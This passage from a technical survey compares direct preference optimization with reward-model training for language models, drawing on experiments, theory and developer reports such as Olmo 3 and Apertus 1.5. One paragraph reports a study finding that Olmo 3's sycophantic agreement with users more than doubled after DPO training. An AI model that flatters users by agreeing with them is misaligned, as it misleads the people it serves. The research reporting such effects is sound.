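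Their method, DP3O, first trains a reward model on the pairs. Let $\hat p$ be its estimate of the chance that the labeled winner really is better, and let $m$ be DPO's margin between the two implicit rewards. The loss is

$$-q\log\sigma(m)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-m),\qquad q=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\hat p,$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much weight the original label keeps. With $\alpha=1$, this is ordinary DPO. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\hat p$ is 0.7, then $q$ is 0.85, and the loss is lowest at a margin of 1.7. This keeps the margin from growing without limit.

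| Method | Average win rate | Training time |
|---|---:|---:|
| DPO | 63.3% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 2.67 hours |

The win rate averages comparisons with the starting model's answers and with the preferred answers in the data. The reward model closed half the gap by this measure, and about a third by the average gain in golden reward, without any fresh outputs. DP3O trails iterative DPO by nearly five points, which makes it hard to call the two comparable, as the paper does.

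Two methods that soften every label by a fixed amount did worse than plain DPO, so at least part of the benefit must have come from the reward model's estimates for individual pairs. But the gain was modest on larger models. DP3O beat DPO by 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 with Mistral 7B and by 1.1 points with Llama 3 8B.

These results seem to conflict with Tang's shuffled-data test, in which a preference model's labels didn't fix offline training. This may be because Tang's pairs recorded only which answer won, while Zhang's method kept the probability. The losses, models and tasks also differed. In both studies, fresh outputs still account for a substantial part of the gap. Swamy and colleagues, who used DPO's loss for both routes, attribute more of it to the reward model.

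*Apertus 1.5* (2026), a technical report on a Swiss family of open models, compares offline DPO, online DPO and reinforcement learning, none of which used a trained reward model. The team applied each method separately to the same 8-billion-parameter checkpoint. AI judges labeled the pairs for both forms of DPO, while programs checked the answers during reinforcement learning. The table shows how well the models followed instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, in single requests (IFEval) and in longer conversations (Multi-IF).

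| Training after supervised fine-tuning | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| Offline DPO | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

Online DPO nearly matched reinforcement learning, even though its judge scored only general helpfulness, while offline DPO added little. The lack of a reward model therefore can't explain offline DPO's small gain.

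The outputs differed in more than freshness, though. The offline pairs came from 24 other models, and three small ones supplied 73% of the rejected answers. A generator can learn to avoid patterns common in those small models' answers without learning much about its own mistakes. The two forms of DPO also used different judges and settings.

### What developers report

For Llama 3, released in 2024, Meta trained a reward model but didn't use it for PPO. In a comment that Lambert quotes in the newsletter Interconnects, a team member described the process as a loop of rejection sampling, supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Rejection sampling uses best-of-N to choose answers for further training. Meta repeated the preference collection six times. The team member said that the loop performed best in tests and was simple enough for separate groups to work on in parallel.

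Llama 3 can therefore be cited as an example of either route. Swamy's team cites the Llama 3 report as an example of training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning, but anyone who looks only at the loss would call it a DPO model.

Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, from the same year, also used both. According to Interconnects, it went through two rounds of supervised fine-tuning and four of preference training, with a form of DPO that uses a reward model's scores. Apple trained reward models to filter answers and then used its own reinforcement learning algorithm. Nvidia was still training reward models on human preferences in 2025, as part of its HelpSteer3 work.

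Some newer open projects skip the trained reward model in their preference stage. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, uses DPO to improve a model's abilities after imitation stops helping. Its "delta learning" pairs match an answer from a strong model with one from a much weaker model. Nobody has to judge these pairs, because the team assumes the stronger model's answer is better. The method relies on the difference between the two answers rather than how good either one is.

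*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's preference data contains 125,000 delta pairs, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 from longer conversations. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks follows DPO. Sycophancy is one of the best-known failures of reward models, but it can also increase under DPO, which doesn't use one. The same paper found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the last stage. The delta pairs raised it more than the judged pairs did.

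DPO has a simple loss, but training with it can still be complicated. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reused Olmo 3's public preference pairs for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. At first, DPO made the model less accurate than it had been after supervised fine-tuning. The mechanisms that spread work evenly across the subnetworks had been set up for much higher learning rates, and the team fixed the problem by turning them off.

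Apertus 1.5 reverses Olmo 3's order, training with automatic checks first and preferences afterward. The 8-billion-parameter model uses only online DPO in its preference stage. The 70-billion-parameter model gave short, brittle answers with online DPO alone, so it gets a round of offline DPO first. The smaller model then goes through a brief final stage, where a judge writes feedback based on the project's charter and the model learns to answer as if it had already seen that feedback.

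| Model | Trained reward model | How it learns preferences | Automatic checks as rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024) | Yes, to select answers | DPO, in six rounds | – |
| Nemotron-4 340B (2024) | Yes | DPO with reward model scores | – |
| Apple's foundation models (2024) | Yes | Reinforcement learning | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Yes, late in training | Reinforcement learning | Throughout reinforcement learning |
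| Olmo 3 (2025) | No | Offline DPO | After DPO |
| Apertus 1.5 8B (2026) | No | Online DPO | Before DPO |
| Apertus 1.5 70B (2026) | No | Offline, then online DPO | Before DPO |

A dash means that the sources discussed here don't settle the question.

The projects without a reward model depend heavily on other developers' models. Alibaba's Qwen models wrote Olmo 3's delta pairs and judged the answers for Apertus. Apertus's offline judge was also one of the 24 models writing answers, and it supplied 21.6% of the preferred ones, so the team says it can't rule out that the judge favored its own answers. These projects avoided training a reward model partly by using preferences that Alibaba had already trained into Qwen.

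Online DPO also takes a lot of computing. The smaller Apertus model wrote 12 answers for each of about 243,000 prompts, or 2.9 million answers in total. The run took less than 12 hours on 24 machines, eight of which only ran the judge.

Closed laboratories disclose little about which methods they use. Even in its account of the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI doesn't explain how it trained its reward signals or whether it also used DPO. Most documented cases come from developers who openly release their models. Many of these developers have smaller budgets and more reason to choose simple methods, so their choices are poor evidence of how the strongest models are trained.

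### Where each route has won

Training with a reward model on fresh outputs has had the clearest advantage when the generator can improve well beyond the answers in the data. Coding and mathematics are the best examples, although the largest gains there came from test cases. A reward model also has an advantage when a developer has many relevant prompts but few labels, as in Ivison's mathematics test.

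This route depends on a good scorer. Zhang's team repeated its experiment with some of the labels flipped at random:

| Labels flipped | DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 63.3% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 11.3% |

When 45% of the labels were flipped, iterative DPO got worse in every round because the reward model mislabeled new pairs and the generator learned from them. Plain DPO trained only on the original pairs, so it added no new labeling errors. Few real datasets are this noisy, but a reward model can be nearly as unreliable on a subject that its training pairs don't cover.

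A scorer's training can matter more than its size. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) replaced the dedicated reward model in online DPO with another small model, fine-tuned as a teacher. The results were substantially worse, although both models had about half a billion parameters. A developer without a reliable scorer may therefore do better with a fixed set of preference pairs than with newly generated outputs that are poorly labeled.

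Fresh outputs can be scored more simply when the main risk is an invalid answer. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) trained a model to write audio settings in a strict format. With a weak KL penalty, offline DPO often made the model break this format. GRPO preserved it because any formatting error received a reward of −1.

Developers have favored offline DPO mainly because it is cheaper and simpler. In Zhang's experiment, it took about a third as long as iterative DPO, and in Ivison's, it scored within about a point of PPO when the labels were good. It makes the most sense when a developer plans a single round of training, the preference pairs include answers similar to the generator's own, and users want better style more than better problem-solving. It can also prepare a model for online training, as it did for the larger Apertus model.

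Online DPO with an AI judge suits developers who have the compute to generate new answers but don't have enough human labels to train a reward model. It worked well for Apertus on instructions that a program can check. None of these experiments compared it with a reward model trained on people's choices for qualities such as humor or tone.

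## Why a separate reward model may learn more from the same labels

Training with a reward model on fresh outputs usually works better than training directly on fixed pairs, even when both methods start from the same human labels. Swamy and colleagues set out to explain why. The result is puzzling because a reward model adds no information to its labels, and neither do the new outputs, since no person judges them. Training with a reward model should therefore at best match direct training.

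### Why the two routes should tie

Under ideal conditions, Swamy's team proved, the detour breaks exactly even. Let $\Pi$ be the set of generators that a network can represent with some setting of its weights. Each generator $\pi$ in this set defines a reward function, $r_\pi(x,y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)$. Leaving out the reference model for now, direct training looks for

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\sum_i\log\sigma\big(\log\pi(y_w^i\mid x^i)-\log\pi(y_l^i\mid x^i)\big).$$

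The two-stage route is to look first for the reward function $\hat r$ that makes the same labels most probable, and then for the generator with the highest sum of average reward and entropy. Entropy measures variety and replaces the KL penalty here.

The theorem's main assumption is that the reward model can represent exactly the functions $r_\pi$ and no others. The first stage then searches the same functions with the same loss as direct training, so it finds $\hat r=\log\hat\pi$. The best generator for a reward makes each answer's probability proportional to $e^{\hat r}$, which gives

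$$\frac{e^{\hat r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{\hat r(x,y')}}=\frac{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'}\hat\pi(y'\mid x)}=\hat\pi(y\mid x).$$

If direct training would give three possible answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the reward model would score them at about −0.5, −1.2 and −2.3. Reinforcement learning would then turn those scores back into the same probabilities.

The result also holds for DPO with a reference model, provided that the network can represent the best possible generator. It requires both routes to find their best solutions, which may not happen in real training, but it doesn't depend on the number of labels or how well they cover the possible answers.

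### The summarization experiment

To test whether the tie holds in practice, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO as the optimizer for both routes so that differences between DPO and PPO couldn't affect the result. The reward model started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint as the generator and learned from the same labels.

The online route used online DPO, in which the reward model ranked 25 new summaries for each prompt in the preference data. All other settings stayed the same.

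With GPT-4o as the judge, the online route's win rate was 10–12 points higher, whether the team used all the labels or only a small fraction of them. Extra training can't explain the gap, because both routes took the same number of steps. A round of online DPO also improved a generator already trained with offline DPO, and improved it more than a second pass over the fixed pairs did.

The team also checked whether the online route had only learned to produce outputs that GPT-4o rates highly. It calculated how probable each generator made the original labels, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The extra online round improved this measure too. But offline DPO never measures that penalty on new outputs, so the improvement could come from better control of the penalty rather than a better fit to the labels.

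### Explanations that fall short

Tang's team concluded that fresh outputs are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues object that the labels on those outputs come from a reward model trained on the old pairs. In principle, one could also calculate the best generator for a given reward without sampling anything. But this argument is about information, so it doesn't settle whether ordinary training needs fresh outputs to find that generator.

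Direct training may also fail to keep the generator close enough to the reference model. Song et al. proved that, for this reason, DPO needs more varied pairs than online methods do. But adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO didn't fully close the gap with online methods in their experiments, and SimPO does well without any reference model. Swamy's comparison used the same form of regularization with and without a separate reward model, and the difference was still large.

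New outputs might make the search easier even if they contain no new information, just as filling in extra squares of a Sudoku makes it easier to finish even when the original squares already determine the answer. To test this, the researchers nearly tripled the number of prompts for online DPO. The win rate barely rose, which is evidence against this idea, although the original outputs may already have helped as much as outputs can.

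The benefit of a separate reward model doesn't require varied pairs. The human labels covered summaries from many different models, and reward models might make better use of such varied data. To test this, the team built a narrower dataset in which the fine-tuned starting model wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the winners. A round of online DPO still improved a generator already trained with offline DPO.

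The narrow dataset also produced a result that helps the case for fresh outputs. When online DPO began from the fine-tuned starting model, it only matched offline DPO. Swamy's team finds this unsurprising, since the reward model was relabeling the same kind of summaries that GPT-4o had already judged. But the gap between the two methods disappeared once the fixed pairs came from the starting model, so part of the original gap probably depended on which model had written the summaries.

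The last existing explanation is that reward models generalize better to unfamiliar outputs. The researchers compared an explicit reward, an implicit reward without a reference model, and DPO's implicit reward, using the same network and labels for all three. The explicit reward was the best at predicting held-out labels, and DPO's was the worst. The ranking was the same when each scorer picked the best of many new summaries. Explicit rewards therefore do generalize better, but they are also better on familiar data, which this explanation does not account for.

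### Judging may be simpler than writing

Swamy and colleagues favor an explanation based on a common pattern in computer science, in which checking a solution is easier than finding one. In their example of a maze, a network has to recognize the walls and the exit to judge a path, but it has to know the right turn at every junction to produce one.

If a fairly simple rule separates good summaries from bad ones, a reward model could learn it from relatively few labels. The network can also represent complicated rules, but there is evidence that training tends to find simple ones without needing more data. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among generators that are best for some simple reward, while direct training searches among all generators.

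Every generator corresponds to a reward function, so it may seem that DPO could learn the simple rule just as easily. The difficulty is that a generator chooses one token at a time. Its probability for each token has to reflect the quality of everything that could follow. In the version with entropy, the value of choosing token $a$ after a partial answer $s$ is

$$Q(s,a)=\log\sum_{y\text{ beginning with }s,a}e^{r(x,y)}.$$

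Deriving these values from a simple reward can take a lot of computation. Reinforcement learning does this computation after the reward model has learned the rule, whereas DPO has to learn the values directly from the labels.

If this explanation is right, the online route should lose its advantage when writing is no harder than judging. Swamy's team tested this in two ways, first by cutting the summaries to two words, less than a tenth of the usual maximum length, with GPT-4o providing the labels. Online DPO then improved on offline DPO by at most about one percentage point.

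The other test used ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with one written by a person. A reward model that has learned to predict this score must in effect encode the human summary, and a generator that encodes it can output it directly. Online DPO did not raise the score. Another pass of offline DPO raised it slightly, so the generator could still improve.

The evidence that ordinary summaries are easy to judge is weaker. Reward models much smaller than the generator were almost as good at choosing the best of many summaries, and larger ones were not visibly better. This could mean that the summaries are easy to judge, but noisy labels could also have kept the larger models from doing better.

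The explanation also implies that the gap should disappear with unlimited labels, because the labels would eventually show the generator what to do in every situation. In the experiment, adding more labels left the gap about the same. The team suggests that the dataset was far too small for the gap to close. That is possible, but it leaves the prediction untested.

### Judging without being able to write

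In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute part of this explanation, the idea that implicit rewards are less accurate because the network has to learn to write good answers as well as recognize them.

An implicit reward depends on how much more likely an answer has become, and an answer can become much more likely while remaining very rare. Suppose that correct answers should score at least $\delta$ higher than incorrect ones. Razin's team proved that an implicit reward can achieve this even if

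$$\pi(\text{correct}\mid x)\le e^{\delta/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct}\mid x).$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1 and $\delta$ at 1, the factor $e^{\delta/\beta}$ is about 22,000. If the reference model gives a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the trained model might do so only once in 45 million, even though it would judge answers perfectly.

The researchers tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but nobody knows a fast method for finding one in every network. Each preference pair contained a valid route and an invalid one. The researchers trained both the implicit and the explicit reward from the same 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The implicit reward identified the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, and the explicit reward did so in 98.0%. When the researchers asked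 the model behind the implicit reward to write valid routes, it produced none, even for networks in its training data.

A model could do this by making the last step of a route less likely whenever the finished route would break the rules. That requires checking the route but not searching for a better one.

The experiment shows that learning to judge doesn't require learning to write, but not that judging is equally easy for both types of reward on every task, since the theorem only establishes that a suitable generator exists. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of writing may explain why DPO produces weaker generators, but deny that it explains why implicit rewards are less accurate.

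### Dependence on particular words

Their own explanation is that implicit rewards depend too much on the exact words in an answer. To show why, they worked out how one training step on a preference pair changes the reward for a new answer. They assumed that the network's hidden states stay fixed and only the output layer changes. For an explicit reward, the change is proportional to

$$h_{\text{new}}\cdot(h_w-h_l),$$

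where $h_{\text{new}}$, $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the hidden states for the new, preferred and rejected answers. Hidden states tend to reflect meaning. A new answer therefore gains if it means roughly the same as the preferred one, even if the two have no words in common.

An implicit reward also depends on which tokens the answers use, because tokens compete for probability. Suppose a model answers a question with "Yes" 40% of the time, "No" 40%, "Absolutely" 5%, "Nope" 5% and other words 10%. Training on pairs that prefer "Yes" to "No" might raise "Yes" to 92% and reduce "No" to 1.7%. With fixed hidden states, "Absolutely" and "Nope" both fall to 1.6%. Their implicit rewards are therefore equal, even though "Absolutely" is the better answer.

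Razin's team proved that, for one-token answers, an implicit reward does no better than chance on tokens absent from the training pairs, while an explicit reward can rank them correctly if the hidden states separate good answers from bad ones.

The effect was even stronger in an experiment that trained the whole network. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four answers that agreed and four that disagreed, and labeled the ones that agreed as preferred. Both types of reward learned to rank these answers perfectly. On paraphrases of the same answers, the explicit reward was still right 100% of the time, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time. This is far worse than chance, so training had lowered the scores of paraphrased agreement below those of paraphrased disagreement. The case is extreme because the training data contained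 only eight answers.

The researchers then trained both types from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using either general chat or mathematics data. The table shows how often each type picked the better answer.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Chat | New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same test answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
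| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The mathematics results fit the explanation well, since the implicit reward was almost perfect on its own dataset but close to chance on another set of mathematics answers. The chat results fit less well. If dependence on words were the main problem, the gap should have widened when the wording changed, but it narrowed from 10.6 points to 6.3. Razin and colleagues argue that new pairs from the same dataset already differ in wording from the training pairs. That could explain the gap on those pairs, but not why it narrowed when the answers were reworded further.

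### Where implicit rewards hold up

The third row of the table is the strongest result in favor of implicit rewards. After training on chat, they beat explicit rewards by almost ten points on mathematics and code, so an explicit reward is not always the safer choice when users ask about subjects unlike the training data. Razin's team leaves explaining this result to future work.

Results without matched training data are harder to interpret. On the RMGAP benchmark of different user preferences, Zhou and Li tested the implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model trained with DPO. It got 55.4% of comparisons right, while the best explicit reward model got 70.0% and guessing would get 50%. The two models had learned from different data, so the type of reward may explain only part of the difference.

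Implicit rewards also do better with a different training target. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao and colleagues argue that scoring answers by a ratio of probabilities is not inherently flawed. They trained the ratio to predict, at every point in a mathematics solution, whether the solution would end correctly. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the step where a solution goes wrong, their 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 39.1, compared with 27.8 for DPO's implicit reward. The method needs final answers that a program can check, so it can't directly replace training on human preferences, but it shows that the loss matters as well as the form of the reward.

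### When each route should win in theory

The equivalence theorem assumes that the reward model and the generator can represent the same reward functions. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) worked out what happens when this assumption fails, starting with the case of unlimited labels and perfect training.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model is too limited |
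|---|---|---|
| **Generator can represent the best possible generator** | Tie | DPO is at least as good |
| **Generator is too limited** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

RLHF does better when only the generator is too limited, because it can learn the true reward and then search for the best generator within those limits. DPO fits the generator to people's choices on the available pairs, which isn't the same as finding the generator with the highest reward. When only the reward model is too limited, RLHF passes its mistakes on to the generator, and DPO avoids them. If both models are limited in exactly the same way, RLHF and DPO again perform equally well, but online DPO can outperform both. In this theory, online DPO gets new labels that reflect people's true preferences, which Swamy's version did not receive.

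Small experiments with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) matched the theory. RLHF beat online DPO when Shi's team froze the first half of the generator's layers, but lost to it when the team trained only the last part of the reward model.

The researchers also found a reason for RLHF to win when both networks are large enough but labels are scarce. They used an example with answers of two tokens, in which only $k$ of the first token's $d$ features affect the reward. A reward model can concentrate on those few features. A generator can't, because its choice of first token also has to reflect what might come next, and that can involve all $d$ features. With $n$ labels and constants left out, the errors in the two learned rewards are roughly

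$$\text{explicit: }\frac{k\log d}{n},\qquad\text{implicit: }\frac{d}{n}.$$

This supports the idea that a reward can be easier to learn than a generator, but the difference may be modest in practice. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that an effective reward model may need only 4.2–7.5% of its features. At those percentages, and with 4,096 features as in Llama 3.1 8B, the formulas imply that DPO needs about 1.6 to 2.9 times as many labels as a separate reward model.

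Achieving the smaller error also requires searching for the best small set of features, which would take too long in a large network. A faster method has a guaranteed error of about $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The proof of DPO's minimum error applies only when $n$ is at least about $d^2$, and with that many labels the faster method's guarantee is no better than $d/n$. The proof therefore shows that a gap can exist, but it does not show that ordinary reward model training benefits from it.

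An experiment with GPT-2 Large offers some practical support. Shi's team trained explicit and implicit rewards on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs about safety and general quality. The explicit reward did better than the implicit one as the number of pairs fell.

### Memorizing random labels

Zhang and colleagues also ran their three-round iterative DPO using an implicit reward, the kind DPO itself learns, to choose the pairs. The average win rate was 63.3% for offline DPO, 66.8% for iterative DPO with the implicit reward, and 72.7% for iterative DPO with an explicit reward. By this measure, fresh outputs with an implicit reward added 3.5 points, and switching to an explicit reward added another 5.9.

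To find out why explicit rewards do better, the team replaced the labels in Anthropic's dialogue data with random ones. These had no pattern to learn, so a model could fit them only by memorizing individual pairs. The team trained both kinds of reward from the same 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model for three epochs at the same learning rate.

The implicit reward memorized the random labels almost perfectly, with a training loss close to zero. The explicit reward's loss stayed near that of random guessing. When the researchers tested both on pairs with their original labels, the implicit reward's loss rose well above the level of guessing, while the explicit reward's stayed close to it.

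Zhang's team concludes that implicit rewards can represent more functions than explicit ones. In the team's model, the output layer has about 103 million weights for the implicit reward and about 2,000 for the explicit one. But the rest of the network is the same size for both and is probably large enough to memorize the labels eventually. Explicit reward models can overfit too, as Llama 2's did.

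A safer conclusion is that implicit rewards memorize labels faster. An implicit reward is a sum of log-ratios, one for each token, so small changes across hundreds of tokens can greatly change an answer's score. An answer's particular words may also help the network memorize its label, which would fit Razin's explanation. Perhaps one in six labels in real preference data is wrong, so faster memorization could do significant harm.

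### An experiment that could decide

Swamy et al. and Razin et al. agree that explicit rewards are often more accurate than implicit rewards trained on the same labels, and that the difference comes from what the models learn from those labels. But Swamy et al. attribute this difference to the task, because writing a good answer is harder than recognizing one, while Razin et al. attribute it to how the implicit reward computes its score from individual words.

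The existing experiments don't settle which explanation is right. The ROUGE-L result fits both, because ROUGE-L scores the use of particular words, so a reward that depends on particular words should do well. Very short answers are more informative, because Swamy's explanation implies that the gap should disappear for them, while Razin's proof that implicit rewards fail on new words applies precisely to one-token answers. The online route's advantage almost vanished with two-word summaries, but that test measured the quality of the generators, not how accurately the two rewards judged unfamiliar words.

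A better test would repeat the summarization experiment with several paraphrases of both summaries in every pair. Each paraphrased pair would keep the original label, after a check that the rewording hadn't changed which summary was better. Both routes would train on the enlarged dataset.

If dependence on words causes the gap, training with the paraphrases should make the implicit reward nearly as accurate as the explicit one and remove much of the 10–12-point difference in win rate. If the gap exists because writing is harder than judging, most of the difference should remain, because paraphrases don't make good summaries much easier to write. A third run, in which the implicit reward ranks the 25 fresh summaries, would show how much of any remaining difference comes from the outputs.

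If paraphrases closed most of the gap, a developer could get much of the benefit of a reward model by using a language model to reword the existing pairs.
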